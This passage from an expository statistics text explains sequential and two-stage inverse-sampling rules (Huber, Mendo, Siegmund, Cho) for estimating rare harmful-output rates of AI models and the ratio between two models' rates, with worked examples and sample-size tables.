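
Even so, 236 is well over twice the 96 given by the normal approximation. Two other results show that nearly all of the difference comes from a loose proof rather than from what a real guarantee requires.

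### Huber's random times

Under Haldane's rule, the distribution of the relative error still depends slightly on p, because N is a whole number and the factor 1−p is never exactly 1. Huber (2013), in *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*, removed this dependence by adding randomness. The procedure is as follows, where k is the number of violations to wait for.

1. For each output, have a computer draw a random time from the exponential distribution with mean 1, and keep a running total.
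2. Stop at the k-th violation and call the total time R.
3. Report (k − 1)/R as the estimated rate.

The outputs can be treated as events on a time line, separated by these random gaps. Because the gaps are exponential, the events form a Poisson process, in which events occur at random at a constant average rate, here one per unit of time. Each output is a violation with probability p, independently of the others, so removing the harmless outputs leaves another Poisson process, with an average rate of p per unit of time. The time between violations is therefore exactly exponential with mean 1/p. Multiplying it by p gives an exponential time with mean 1, whatever p is.

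So pR is a sum of k independent exponential times with mean 1, and it has a gamma distribution with shape k, which statistical software can calculate to any accuracy. The estimate divided by the true rate is (k−1)/(pR), so the distribution of the relative error depends only on k. Stein's proof needed a quantity like this, whose distribution doesn't depend on the unknown parameter. Such a quantity arises naturally from normal data, but Huber had to construct one for violations.

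The evaluator can find the smallest sufficient k by direct calculation. The estimate is within 20% of the truth when pR lies between (k−1)/1.2 and (k−1)/0.8. For k = 97 those limits are 80 and 120, and a gamma variable with shape 97 falls outside them in just under 5% of runs. For k = 96 it falls outside the corresponding limits in just over 5%. So 97 violations are enough to guarantee this precision at every rate, only one or two more than the normal approximation suggests.

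Under the same distribution, stopping at 27 violations gives a typical error of 20%, but only about a 71% chance of an error within 20%. Raising that chance to 95% requires stopping at 97 violations, which takes 3.6 times as many outputs and lowers the typical error to about 10%. An evaluator who advertises "20% precision" should therefore say whether they mean a typical error of 20% or a 95% chance of an error within 20%.

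The random times contain no information about the model, so two evaluators with identical outputs would report slightly different rates. For model 2 with k = 97, the average sample is 194,000 outputs and this noise is about 0.2% of the rate, negligible beside the 20% margin. The noise matters more for common events. *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (Huber, 2022) therefore uses the random times only in a rough first stage, which finds a probable lower limit for p. The second stage counts plain draws and uses that limit to choose how many successes to wait for. At p = 90%, with a 10% margin and a 1% failure rate, the two-stage method cuts the required number of draws by about a quarter. At p = 10% with the same settings it saves nothing, so it is of little use for rare violations.

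### What no rule can do

Huber also gave formulas for the average sample size. To keep the relative error within ε with probability at least 1−δ, for ε below 3/4, the random-times method needs on average at most about

2 ln(2/δ) / [ε² p (1 − 4ε/3)]

outputs. For a 20% margin at 95% this is 252/p, much more than the exact 97/p, because the formula again relies on a convenient tail bound. Its use is to show how the cost grows. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of outputs, and halving the violation rate doubles it.

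The second formula is a lower bound. Any method that keeps the promise for all p up to 1/2 needs on average at least

(1+2ε)(1−δ) ln((2−δ)/δ) / (5ε² p)

outputs. The proof turns estimation into a test between two rates. Suppose the rate is known to be either 0.05% or 0.05%/1.2², which is about 0.035%. An estimate that is accurate to within a factor of 1.2 settles which it is, since it falls above 0.0417% in one case and below it in the other. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses the fewest draws, on average, of all tests with given error rates. An accurate estimate therefore cannot take fewer draws than Wald's test does, and a formula for those gives the bound.

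For a 20% relative margin at 95% confidence, the lower bound is about 24/p outputs. That is roughly 49,000 outputs for model 2 and 24 million for a violation rate of one in a million. The bound covers every stopping rule and every formula for the estimate, so an evaluator who only draws independent outputs and labels them cannot avoid the factor 1/p. The random-times method achieves 97/p, about four times the lower bound. Huber argues from the normal approximation that the true minimum is probably closer to 97/p, but does not prove it.

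Mendo and Hernando obtained an exact answer to a narrower question. They considered only rules that stop at the r-th violation, and asked for the highest confidence that any estimate based on such a sample can guarantee at every rate. The answer depends on r and on M, the largest acceptable estimate divided by the smallest. For a 20% margin, M = 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. If G(t) is the probability that a gamma variable with shape r is below t, the highest guaranteed confidence is

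G(rM ln M/(M−1)) − G(r ln M/(M−1)).

At r = 94 the two limits are 114.3 and 76.2, and the confidence is just above 95%. The confidence falls just below 95% at r = 93, so this guarantee requires at least 94 violations, whatever formula is used for the estimate.

The proof resembles the argument in which 100 possible means were too many for one narrow interval. It uses a long series of possible rates, each 1.5 times smaller than the one before, so that their ranges of acceptable estimates do not overlap. Each N gives one estimate, which is acceptable for at most one of those rates. The best strategy assigns each N to the rate under which it is most probable. For small rates, the success probability averaged over a long series is then given by the formula above, and at least one rate must have a success probability no higher than that average.

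The estimate that achieves this limit is 91.5/(N+1), slightly lower than Haldane's 93/(N−1). It is biased downwards by about 1.6%. The adjustment helps because the unbiased estimate errs more often in one direction: with Huber's method and k = 97, it is more than 20% too high in 3.6% of runs and more than 20% too low in 1.4%. Shifting all the estimates down a little balances the two risks. (The guarantee needs M to be large enough for the chosen r, which it is here.)

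The table collects the counts for one rate.

| Promise | Method | Violations | Average outputs, model 2 | Guaranteed at every rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error of 20% | Haldane's estimate | 27 | 54,000 | Yes |
| Within 20%, 95% of the time | Mendo and Hernando, optimum | 94 | 188,000 | Yes |
| Same | Normal approximation | 96 | 192,000 | No |
| Same | Huber, exact calculation | 97 | 194,000 | Yes |
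| Same | Chen | 236 | 472,000 | Yes |
| Same | Chebyshev's inequality | 502 | 1,004,000 | Yes |

For a single rate, then, the problem is essentially solved.

### Siegmund's interval for two rates

Comparing two models requires two samples, and the evaluator usually wants some say in their relative size. Siegmund (1980), in *A Sequential Confidence Interval for the Odds Ratio*, a Stanford technical report that appeared as a journal paper in 1982, took outputs in pairs, one from each population. The target was the odds ratio,

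[p1/(1−p1)] / [p2/(1−p2)],

which is almost the same as the rate ratio when violations are rare. In the running example it is 4.006 instead of 4. Siegmund wanted a confidence interval of fixed width for its logarithm. On the original scale, such an interval extends from the estimate divided by a fixed factor to the estimate multiplied by the same factor, so this is a promise about relative error.

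After n pairs, let s1 and s2 be the numbers of violations and f1 and f2 the numbers of harmless outputs. The evaluator stops at the first n for which

1/s1 + 1/f1 + 1/s2 + 1/f2 ≤ 1/c,

where c is a constant chosen in advance. The left-hand side is the usual estimate of the variance of the log odds ratio, so the rule amounts to sampling until the estimated variance is small enough. The interval is the observed log odds ratio plus or minus z/√c, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

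With c = 25, the typical error is about 20%, and the running example takes about 62,500 pairs. The 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by 1.48 to the estimate multiplied by 1.48.

This rule works much better than a fixed sample when violations are rare. Every term on the left must be below 1/c, so with c = 25 sampling can't stop until each model has produced at least 26 violations. Siegmund's rule therefore includes a version of Haldane's, and like Haldane's it has no upper limit on the sample size.

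Siegmund proved that as c grows, the coverage approaches the intended level and the average number of pairs approaches c times [1/(p1(1−p1)) + 1/(p2(1−p2))], which is what an evaluator who knew the rates would need. Both results hold uniformly, meaning that a single large c works for all values of p1 and p2, whereas no fixed sample size n is large enough for all rates. But the theorems do not establish how large c has to be, so an evaluator who needs the coverage at c = 25 has to simulate it or calculate it numerically.

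Siegmund cites unpublished computations by H. Levene for a single rate, in which the theory was a good approximation for c above 10 and a reasonable one for c as low as 3. Siegmund thought similar results were likely for two populations. An evaluator comparing two models can probably rely on the theory with c = 25, but this is less certain than the exact results available for one rate.

The usual correction of adding 0.5 to the counts of violations and harmless outputs reduces bias when the sample size is fixed. For a single rate under the sequential rule, Siegmund calculated that the evaluator should subtract 0.5 instead. When violations are rare, sampling tends to stop just after one has arrived, so the observed count is slightly too high. Haldane's r − 1 adjusts the count in the same direction. Siegmund did not know the right correction for two rates and used none.

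Siegmund noted that the method adapts easily to any fixed ratio between the two sample sizes, so an evaluator could take four outputs from model 2 for each one from model 1, for example. Changing the ratio during sampling might save a few more outputs, but Siegmund thought the saving too small to justify the complication.

### Cho's intervals for the risk ratio

Hokwon Cho's *Approximate Confidence Limits for the Ratio of Two Binomial Variates* (2013) gives a confidence interval for the ratio p1/p2. It extends an earlier sequential method from equal sample sizes to unequal ones. The investigator fixes the sample-size ratio λ and a half-width d, takes an initial sample, and then continues sampling one step at a time. At each step, they use the data so far to recalculate the sample size that a normal approximation would require, and stop once the actual sample is that large. The interval is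 the estimated ratio plus or minus d.

Cho proved that the coverage approaches the intended level as d shrinks to zero, but for practical values of d it could fall well short. In one simulation, with rates of 60% and 30%, λ = 0.8 and d = 0.6, intervals meant to cover the true ratio 90% of the time did so in 78.7% of 5,000 runs. With d = 0.4, the coverage rose to 87.5%. Such rules can stop too early because they check the data repeatedly, and a single misleadingly low estimate of the variance can end the sampling.

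The main simulations used rates between 20% and 80%, so they are weak evidence for violation rates hundreds of times lower. The running example shows how the rule can fail at such low rates. The true ratio is 4, and we assume equal samples, 90% confidence and d = 0.8, which is 20% of the true ratio. Model 2 produces one fifth of all violations, so in 4% of runs the first two violations both come from model 2. Cho's estimate adds 0.5 to each count, giving 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. The estimated variance is then so low that the rule stops at once, and the resulting estimate is 0.2 ± 0.8. The evaluator would conclude that the more dangerous model is the safer one. Siegmund's rule avoids this error because it requires a minimum number of violations from both models.

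Cho (2019), in *Two-Stage Procedure for the Risk Ratio of two Binomials*, replaced the continual checking with a pilot sample. As Wu and Kawai describe the procedure, the investigator uses the pilot to estimate the variance, then collects enough further observations to reach the total that the fixed width requires. Cho presents the two-stage version as a remedy for the poor coverage of the purely sequential method. It is also more practical, since few evaluation teams want to recompute a stopping rule after every output.

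Its theory is again for large samples, with first-order approximations supported by simulations. Its fixed width for the ratio and its pilot sample both limit its use for rare violations. The fixed width is a guarantee about absolute error, like Chapman's. If the pilot's size is fixed beforehand, the total sample has an upper limit, which rules out an exact relative guarantee. And when the pilot contains no violations, the size of the second sample depends mostly on the correction the investigator applies to a count of zero.

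### A guarantee without control of the sample sizes

An exact guarantee for the ratio is in fact not hard to get if the evaluator gives up control of the sample sizes. Mendo's method for the odds p/(1−p) multiplies an estimate of p by an independent estimate of 1/(1−p), and the same idea works for two models. Sample model 1 until it has produced r1 violations, which takes N1 outputs, and model 2 until it has produced r2 violations, which takes N2. Then report

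θ̂ = (r1 − 1)/(N1 − 1) × N2/r2.

The first factor averages p1, and the second averages 1/p2 because N2 averages r2/p2. The samples are independent, so the product averages exactly p1/p2. (No unbiased estimate of θ exists with fixed sample sizes, but letting them vary removes the obstacle.) The relative variance of the first factor is below 1/(r1−2) and that of the second is below 1/r2, which gives

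E[(θ̂ − θ)²]/θ² < (1 + 1/(r1−2))(1 + 1/r2) − 1.

With r1 = 53 and r2 = 51, the right-hand side is 0.0396, so the typical error is below 20% at every pair of rates.

The difficulty is the number of outputs from each model. In the running example, the averages are 26,500 for model 1 and 102,000 for model 2. In general the sample-size ratio is

λ = (r1/p1)/(r2/p2) = (r1/r2)/θ.

To get samples of equal size, the evaluator would have to set r1/r2 equal to θ, the quantity they are trying to estimate. If θ were 100, the rule above would take almost 100 times as many outputs from model 2 as from model 1. That is awkward for anyone who wants to give both models the same prompts or has a separate budget for each.

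Mendo's survey of earlier work on the ratio lists other methods, including intervals based on independent inverse binomial sampling of the two populations, but their coverage is approximate or holds only in the limit. Siegmund's rule and Cho's sequential rule let the evaluator fix λ, but neither gives an exact guarantee at any finite sample size. Separate inverse sampling gives that guarantee, but λ then depends on the unknown θ. As of 2022, no rule gave the guarantee while letting the evaluator fix λ.

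## A two-stage rule for the ratio that holds at every rate, 2025

At the end of the 2024 paper on the odds, Mendo suggested a way to guarantee the precision of a ratio while still controlling λ. A small sample from each population would give a rough estimate of p1/p2, which the evaluator would use to choose the violation counts for a second, larger sample. Mendo developed this idea in a paper of March 2025, last revised in March 2026. The resulting estimator is unbiased and meets the target error A at every pair of rates, and the ratio of its average sample sizes stays close to the λ the evaluator chooses.

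### The procedure

The evaluator chooses A and λ. The value of A determines two pilot counts, r1 and r2, which are 5 and 7 when A = 0.04. The evaluator then proceeds as follows.

1. Draw outputs from model 1 until r1 violations have appeared, and call the number of outputs M1. Do the same for model 2 with r2 violations, and call the number of outputs M2.
2. Calculate X = (M2 − ½)/(M1 − ½).
3. Use X, A and λ to calculate two new violation counts, s1 and s2.
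4. Set the pilot outputs aside. Draw fresh outputs from model 1 until s1 violations have appeared, which takes N1 outputs, and from model 2 until s2 have appeared, which takes N2.
5. Report

θ̂ = (s1 − 1)N2 / (s2(N1 − 1)).

X is large when violations take much longer to appear in model 2 than in model 1, so it contains the pilot's information about θ. The two halves are a small correction that matters only when violations are common.

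### Why the error stays within the target

The estimate uses the same formula as separate inverse sampling of the two models, but the violation counts are now random because they depend on the pilot.

Once the pilot is over, though, s1 and s2 are just two known numbers, and the fresh outputs have no connection with the pilot outputs. The earlier results for fixed counts therefore apply. For any given pilot, the estimate averages exactly θ, and its relative variance is below

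(1 + 1/(s1−2))(1 + 1/s2) − 1 = 1/(s1−2) + 1/s2 + 1/((s1−2)s2).

Step 3 accepts only pairs (s1, s2) for which the right-hand side is at most A, so the relative variance is below A for every possible pilot.

It remains to average over pilots. In general, the variance of an estimate from a two-stage design has two parts: the average variance within a pilot, and the variance between the average estimates that different pilots lead to. Here the second part is zero, because every pilot leads to an average estimate of θ. The first part is an average of numbers that are all below Aθ². So the estimator is unbiased overall and

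E[(θ̂ − θ)²] / θ² < A for all p1 and p2 strictly between 0 and 1.

This step needs an unbiased second-stage estimate. A bias that depended on s1 and s2 would vary from pilot to pilot and add to the error.

The bound doesn't include either rate. Leaving them out loosens it very little when violations are rare, because the exact variance differs from the bound mainly by factors of 1 − p1 and 1 − p2. The bound also sets a minimum number of violations for the second stage. At A = 0.04, both 1/(s1−2) and 1/s2 must be below 0.04, so the evaluator always waits for at least 28 violations from model 1 and 26 from model 2. Neither stage has a maximum number of outputs, because the impossibility argument rules out capped samples.

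### How the pilot sets the second-stage counts

Many pairs of counts meet the same target. With A = 0.04, the evaluator could wait for 52 violations from model 1 and 51 from model 2, or for 129 and 32, or for 446 and 27. The bound on the relative variance is between 0.039 and 0.040 in all three cases. The pairs differ in how they divide the outputs between the models, and the evaluator uses the pilot only to help choose among them.

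Over both stages, model 1 needs (r1 + s1)/p1 outputs on average and model 2 needs (r2 + s2)/p2. For these to be in the ratio λ, the counts must satisfy

(r1 + s1)/(r2 + s2) = λθ.

The evaluator doesn't know θ, but X is typically close to θ × r2/r1. Replacing θ with X × r1/r2 would balance the samples if every pilot were accurate, but in practice it would make model 1's average sample too large, because s1 grows roughly in proportion to X and X is skewed by pilots that overestimate θ. With pilot counts of 5 and 7, X is typically 1.4θ, but its average is about r2θ/(r1−1), or 1.75θ.

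Mendo therefore keeps the form of the equation but adjusts the constants:

(s1 + δ1)/(s2 + δ2) = γX,

where

γ = λ√[r1(r1−1) / (r2(r2−1))],

δ1 = (1/A + r1 + 3)√[(r1−1)(r2−1) / (r1r2)] − 1/A − 2, and

δ2 = δ1 + 2.

The second equation sets the error bound equal to the target:

1/(s1−2) + 1/s2 + 1/((s1−2)s2) = A.

Two equations with two unknowns give a quadratic with one usable solution.

For λ = 1 and A = 0.04, the constants are γ = 0.690, δ1 = 0.327 and δ2 = 2.327. A first-order approximation to the solution shows why they work:

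s1 ≈ 27 + 18.9X and s2 ≈ 25 + 39.6/X.

On average X is about 1.75θ and 1/X is about 0.83/θ, so s1 averages about 27 + 33θ and s2 about 25 + 33/θ. Adding the pilot counts of 5 and 7, and one more violation per model as an allowance for rounding, gives 33 + 33θ for model 1 and 33 + 33/θ for model 2. Dividing the first by p1 and the second by p2 gives the same number of outputs in both cases,

33/p1 + 33/p2,

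whatever the value of θ. In the running example this is 82,500 outputs per model, and the true averages are somewhat lower because the approximation errs on the high side.

The pilot takes two more violations from model 2 than from model 1 so that the totals over both stages are even. The error bound contains s1 − 2 but s2 with nothing subtracted, so the second stage requires two more violations from model 1 than from model 2.

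### The running example

With p1 = 0.2% and p2 = 0.05%, the fifth violation from model 1 takes 2,500 outputs on average and the seventh from model 2 takes 14,000. Suppose the pilot gives exactly these numbers. Then

X = 13,999.5/2,499.5 = 5.601 and γX = 3.865.

The first equation becomes s1 = 3.865 s2 + 8.666. Substituting this into the second gives s2 = 31.33 and s1 = 129.74.

Violation counts must be whole numbers, and rounding must not push the error bound above the target. The evaluator can round one count up and the other down, or round both up. Rounding to 130 and 31 gives

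1/128 + 1/31 + 1/(128 × 31) = 0.0403,

which is too high. Rounding to 129 and 32 gives

1/127 + 1/32 + 1/(127 × 32) = 0.0394,

which is within the target. The evaluator therefore waits for 129 violations from model 1 and 32 from model 2, which takes on average 64,500 and 64,000 fresh outputs. If the second stage happened to take 60,000 and 70,000, the estimate would be

(128 × 70,000)/(32 × 59,999) = 4.67,

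about 17% above the true ratio of 4.

The next table compares this pilot with two misleading ones. To get the ratio that a pilot suggests, divide 5/M1 by 7/M2.

| Pilot outputs, model 1 and model 2 | Ratio the pilot suggests | s1 and s2 | Average second-stage outputs, model 1 and model 2 | Typical error (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 7,000 | 1 | 52 and 51 | 26,000 and 102,000 | 20.0% |
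| 2,500 and 14,000 | 4 | 129 and 32 | 64,500 and 64,000 | 19.8% |
| 1,250 and 28,000 | 16 | 446 and 27 | 223,000 and 54,000 | 19.8% |

In the first row, the models look equally harmful in the pilot, and the evaluator takes about four times as many fresh outputs from model 2 as from model 1. In the last row, the pilot overstates the ratio fourfold, which reverses the imbalance. The typical error is at most 20% in every row. Few pilots are this misleading. About 1% give an estimated ratio of 1 or less, and under 2% give one of 16 or more.

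Even the accurate pilot leads to slightly unequal totals, 67,000 outputs for model 1 and 78,000 for model 2. The rule balances the average totals over all pilots, and occasional very large samples from model 1, like the one in the last row, raise its average to match model 2's.

The guarantee applies to the mean squared error. With 129 and 32 violations, the estimate is within 20% of the true ratio in only about 69% of runs. An evaluator who wants to guarantee a 95% chance of being that close can use Chebyshev's inequality and set A to 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002, but this takes about 1.3 million outputs per model on average. A normal approximation suggests that A = 0.0104 is enough, which takes about 270,000 outputs per model.

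### The size of the pilot

The pilot must produce at least three violations from each model to control the sample sizes. The error guarantee doesn't need this minimum, since it holds for any s1 and s2 that satisfy the bound.

Suppose the pilot stopped at the first violation from model 1, so that r1 = 1. Sometimes that violation comes very early, which makes M1 very small and X very large, and the evaluator then needs a very large number of violations in the second stage. The average of 1/M1 is about p1 ln(1/p1), so the average of X/θ grows without limit as p1 falls. So does the second-stage sample size relative to what an evaluator who knew the rates would need. With r1 = 2, the average of X/θ stays bounded but its variance still grows without limit. When r1 is at least 3, both stay bounded. The same applies to r2 and 1/X, which determines model 2's sample. Mendo's bounds on the averages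 of X and 1/X therefore have r1 − 2 and r2 − 2 in their denominators.

The rule allows a pilot of three, but that is not always sensible. Even with counts of 5 and 7, the standard deviation of X is about 72% of its average when violations are rare. A larger pilot would estimate the ratio better and balance the samples more reliably, but it would use more outputs that do not enter the final estimate.

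Mendo chooses r1 with a formula that depends only on A. The chosen r1 is the smallest value, starting from 3, for which the straight-line approximations to s1 and s2 are never too low. The average sample sizes calculated from those approximations are then proven upper limits. At A = 0.04, r1 = 4 just fails this test and r1 = 5 passes. Mendo also simulated every r1 from 3 to 50, and the formula's choice gave average sample sizes at or very near the minimum.

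This formula needs no prior information about the unknown quantities, unlike Seelbinder's and Moshman's methods for Stein's rule, because a pilot that runs until it reaches a set number of violations has nearly the same relative accuracy whatever the violation rate.

### How the rule differs from Stein's

With Stein's rule, a pilot that underestimates the variance lowers the coverage, and the promised confidence is only an average over pilots.

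The evaluator uses Mendo's pilot to estimate the ratio of the two rates, but only to balance the samples. They choose s1 and s2 to meet the required precision, and inverse sampling achieves it at any rate. A poor pilot therefore increases the number of outputs needed but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The guarantee holds for each pilot separately as well as on average, so an evaluator who suspects after seeing the pilot that it was unlucky can still rely on the 20% precision.

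This is also the main improvement over Cho's 2019 two-stage procedure, in which an inaccurate pilot can make the interval unreliable when violations are rare.

Stein's rule makes better use of the pilot data because it includes them in the final average. Mendo's rule leaves them out of the estimate and always needs a second stage.

Pooling the two stages would cause the same kind of bias as in Birnbaum and Healy's method, because the pilot outputs also determine s1 and s2. If violations from model 2 are slow to appear in the pilot, s2 is low, and the pooled estimate of 1/p2 tends to be too high. If violations from model 1 are slow to appear, s1 is low, and the pooled estimate of p1 tends to be too low. These two biases push the estimated ratio in opposite directions, but they need not cancel exactly at every pair of rates.

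### What the guarantee costs

Mendo measures the cost by the efficiency, which compares the estimator's variance with the Cramér–Rao bound for a fixed-size design with the same average sample sizes. When violations are rare, the efficiency is at least about

1/(1 + A(r1 + 3)).

The table gives the pilot counts and this lower limit for three targets.

| Target A | Typical error | r1 and r2 | Efficiency, at least about |
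|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 9 and 11 | 89% |
| 0.04 | 20% | 5 and 7 | 76% |
| 0.09 | 30% | 3 and 5 | 65% |

Since r1 is roughly 1/√A, the loss shrinks in proportion to the typical error, and the efficiency approaches 100% for very demanding targets.

In the running example, the 76% is 62,500 divided by 82,500, where 62,500 is the number of outputs per model that an evaluator who knew both rates would need and 82,500 is the upper limit. Part of the difference is the pilot, which takes on average 2,500 outputs from model 1 and 14,000 from model 2. Most of the rest comes from pilots that divide the second stage badly. An evaluator who knew the ratio but not the rates could skip the pilot and would need only about 63,000 outputs per model. Not knowing the ratio, rather than the rates themselves, therefore accounts for almost all of the extra outputs that the two-stage rule needs compared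 with a fixed sample of the right size.

The Cramér–Rao bound is a convenient benchmark here, but it may not be the true limit. For a single population, the statistician Jacob Wolfowitz showed in 1947 that the bound also applies to sequential designs if the average sample size replaces the fixed one, and Mendo used that result to judge the estimators of the odds. Mendo knows of no equivalent result for two populations, so an efficiency of 80% doesn't rule out a sequential design that does better than the fixed-size bound. Some improvement is possible when violations are rare, since the paired estimator Mendo published in 2026 is more efficient in that case.

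### What the simulations found

Mendo simulated the estimator a million times for each combination of target, rates and λ. The relative mean squared error was below the target in every case. At A = 0.04 the efficiency was around 80%, a little above the guaranteed minimum.

The error was close to the target when the target was small and well below it when the target was large. One reason is that the pilot can't be smaller than three violations, even when a loose target would allow a smaller one. Another is that s1 and s2 are rounded up, which has a large effect when they are small. Mendo examined a case with p1 = 40%, p2 = 2.5% and λ = 1. At a target of 0.562, s2 averaged 1.86 before rounding and was almost always rounded up to 2. At a slightly stricter target of 0.501, it averaged 2.09 and was almost always rounded up to 3. The extra violation reduced the relative mean squared error from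 about 0.50 to 0.34. These targets correspond to typical errors of over 70%, so few evaluators would use them. At A = 0.04, where both counts are at least 26, rounding matters much less.

In the same case, the second stage varied widely. At the target of 0.562, s1 averaged 109 with a standard deviation of 77, because a pilot of three violations from model 1 gives only a rough estimate of the ratio. An evaluator who has to reserve computing time or pay human judges should plan for this spread as well as for the average.

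The error also fell further below the target when violations were common, because the bound leaves out the factors 1 − p1 and 1 − p2. If the first model's violation rate is 40%, 1 − p1 is 0.6. Both factors are above 0.99 at the rates in the running example, so the error there should be only slightly below the target.

Mendo's simulations used higher violation rates than the running example, but this matters much less than it did for Cho's sequential intervals because Mendo's proof covers every pair of rates. The simulations are needed only to show how tight the bounds are. When Mendo kept θ fixed and changed the overall level of the rates, the average sample sizes multiplied by √(p1p2) did not visibly change, which suggests that the results carry over to rarer violations.

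### Estimating the logarithm of the ratio

The evaluator can also estimate log θ, the natural logarithm of the ratio. The target A then applies to the mean squared error, E[(estimate − log θ)²], with no division by the true value, because an absolute error in log θ corresponds to a relative error in θ. With A = 0.04, the typical error in log θ is 0.2, so the typical estimate of the ratio is too high or too low by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22.

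The method needs an unbiased estimate of log p from inverse binomial sampling. If sampling stops at the r-th violation, after N outputs, the estimate is

−(1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/(N−1)).

This sum is close to log(N/r), so the estimate is close to log(r/N), the logarithm of the observed rate. The case r = 1 shows why it is exactly unbiased. The term 1/k is part of the sum only if the first k outputs contain no violation, which has probability (1−p)^k. The average of the sum is therefore

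(1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + … = −log p,

by the standard series for the logarithm, and the minus sign in front gives log p. Mendo proved the result for larger r, using a general theorem by Morris DeGroot from 1959.

The variance of this estimate is below 1/(r−1) at every rate. The proof rests on the inequality

(log x)² ≤ x + 1/x − 2.

Here x is Np/r, the number of outputs divided by its expected value. The average of x is 1, and the average of 1/x is below r/(r−1), so the average of the right-hand side is below 1/(r−1). Mendo's full proof also deals with the small difference between the sum and the logarithm.

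For two models, the evaluator subtracts the estimate of log p2 from the estimate of log p1, and the variance is below

1/(s1−1) + 1/(s2−1).

The two-stage procedure is the same, except that this bound treats the models alike, so the pilot counts are equal. At A = 0.04, both are 5. In the running example, a typical pilot of 2,500 and 10,000 outputs leads to second-stage counts of 127 and 33, close to the 129 and 32 for the ratio itself. The amount of sampling is therefore nearly the same, and the choice depends on how people will use the result.

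Relative error is larger for an overestimate than for an underestimate by the same factor, which is one reason to prefer the logarithm. If the true ratio is 4, an estimate of 40 has a relative error of 900%, but an estimate of 0.4 has one of only 90%. Both estimates are off by a factor of ten, so their errors are the same size on the log scale.

The logarithm is also better for averaging several comparisons. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, notes that researchers usually take logarithms of ratios before analysing them, because ratios of 0.5 and 2 are opposites but don't average to 1. Suppose model 1 has half of model 2's violation rate on one set of prompts and twice its rate on another. The average ratio is 1.25, which makes model 1 look worse. If the evaluator swaps the models, the average is still 1.25, but now model 2 looks worse. The logarithms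 average to zero either way. Swapping the models only changes the sign of log θ, whereas 1/θ̂ is a biased estimate of 1/θ and the error guarantee doesn't carry over to it.

The ratio θ is more useful than its logarithm for predicting numbers of violations. If model 2 produces 1,000 violations a month, a company that replaces it with model 1 for the same traffic should expect 1,000 × θ, so an unbiased estimate of θ gives an unbiased prediction. Exponentiating an estimate of log θ overestimates the ratio by about 2% on average when A = 0.04, because the exponential function magnifies overestimates more than underestimates.

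### Estimating the odds ratio

When harmful outputs are common, the rate ratio depends heavily on whether the evaluator counts harmful or harmless outputs. Suppose an attack makes one model produce harmful outputs 90% of the time and another 99% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 0.91, so the models look nearly equal, but the first gives a harmless output ten times as often as the second. The odds ratio gives the same comparison whichever outcome is counted. The odds of a harmful output are 9 for the first model and 99 for the second, so the odds ratio is 1/11. Counting harmless outputs instead gives the reciprocal, 11.

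Mendo's version for the odds ratio estimates the odds p1/(1−p1) for model 1 and the inverse odds (1−p2)/p2 for model 2, then multiplies them. The second stage therefore has to wait for both kinds of output. From model 1, the evaluator draws outputs until s1 violations have appeared, then draws more until s1 − 2 harmless outputs have appeared. For model 2 the targets are s2 − 2 violations and s2 harmless outputs. The resulting estimate is unbiased, and its relative variance is below

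1/(s1−2) + 1/(s2−2) + 1/((s1−2)(s2−2)).

The average length of the second stage is now roughly proportional to 1/(p(1−p)) for each model, since either outcome may be the rare one. To balance the samples, the evaluator must use the pilot to estimate the ratio of p1(1−p1) to p2(1−p2). The pilot consists of repeated attempts to draw one violation and one harmless output from a model. Before each attempt, the evaluator tosses a fair coin to decide which kind must come first. If the first output is the wrong kind, the attempt fails and no second output is needed. An attempt succeeds with probability p(1−p) and takes 1.5 outputs on average, whatever the value of p. At A = 0.04, the pilot continues until each model has four successful attempts.

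These attempts make the pilot slightly larger and lower the guaranteed efficiency at A = 0.04 from about 76% to 74%. When violations are rare, the odds ratio almost equals the rate ratio, so the extra steps bring little benefit. A fourth version estimates the logarithm of the odds ratio, with a variance below 1/(s1 − 5/4) + 1/(s2 − 5/4). In Mendo's simulations, all four versions had similar efficiency for small targets.

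## What an uneven split between the models costs

An evaluator using Mendo's two-stage rule can meet a fixed target error at any sample-size ratio λ, but an uneven split can require many more outputs.

### The average sample sizes

Mendo proves that model 1 needs on average fewer than

F(1/p1 + λ/p2)

outputs over the two stages, and model 2 fewer than

F(1/(λp1) + 1/p2).

The factor F is 1/A + r1 + 3, where r1 is the number of violations the pilot requires from model 1. F is 33 at A = 0.04 and 112 at A = 0.01, so halving the typical error from 20% to 10% takes about 3.4 times as many outputs. The first expression is exactly λ times the second.

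The table gives these upper limits for the running example (p1 = 0.2%, p2 = 0.05%) at A = 0.04. The last column is each sample size multiplied by the violation rate.

| λ | Outputs, model 1 | Outputs, model 2 | Total outputs | Expected violations, model 1 and model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,100 | 231,000 | 254,100 | 46 and 116 |
| 0.25 | 33,000 | 132,000 | 165,000 | 66 and 66 |
| 0.5 | 49,500 | 99,000 | 148,500 | 99 and 50 |
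| 1 | 82,500 | 82,500 | 165,000 | 165 and 41 |
| 4 | 280,500 | 70,100 | 350,600 | 561 and 35 |
| 10 | 676,500 | 67,700 | 744,200 | 1,353 and 34 |

A moderate imbalance barely increases the total number of outputs needed if it favours model 2, which produces violations less often. Taking twice as many outputs from model 2 as from model 1 even requires slightly fewer in total than taking equal numbers. Favouring model 1 quickly increases the total. At λ = 10, the evaluator takes ten outputs from model 1 for each output from model 2. Model 2 has to produce about 34 violations, and by then model 1 has produced over 1,300, far more than the comparison needs.

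Neither model's average sample size can shrink indefinitely. As λ grows, model 2's average falls towards 33/p2, or 66,000 outputs, while model 1's grows without limit. As λ approaches zero, model 1's average falls towards 33/p1, or 16,500 outputs. The 33 in both limits is the number of violations in the pilot plus the minimum number required in the second stage (5 + 28 for model 1 and 7 + 26 for model 2).

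The violation rate of the model with the smaller share of the outputs also has more influence on the total number of outputs, as Mendo points out. Suppose the evaluator chooses λ = 10. If model 2's violation rate is half of what they expected, the total nearly doubles, to about 1.47 million outputs. If model 1's rate is half of what they expected, the total rises by only 2.4%. An evaluator planning an uneven split should therefore put most effort into guessing the violation rate of the model that gets fewer outputs.

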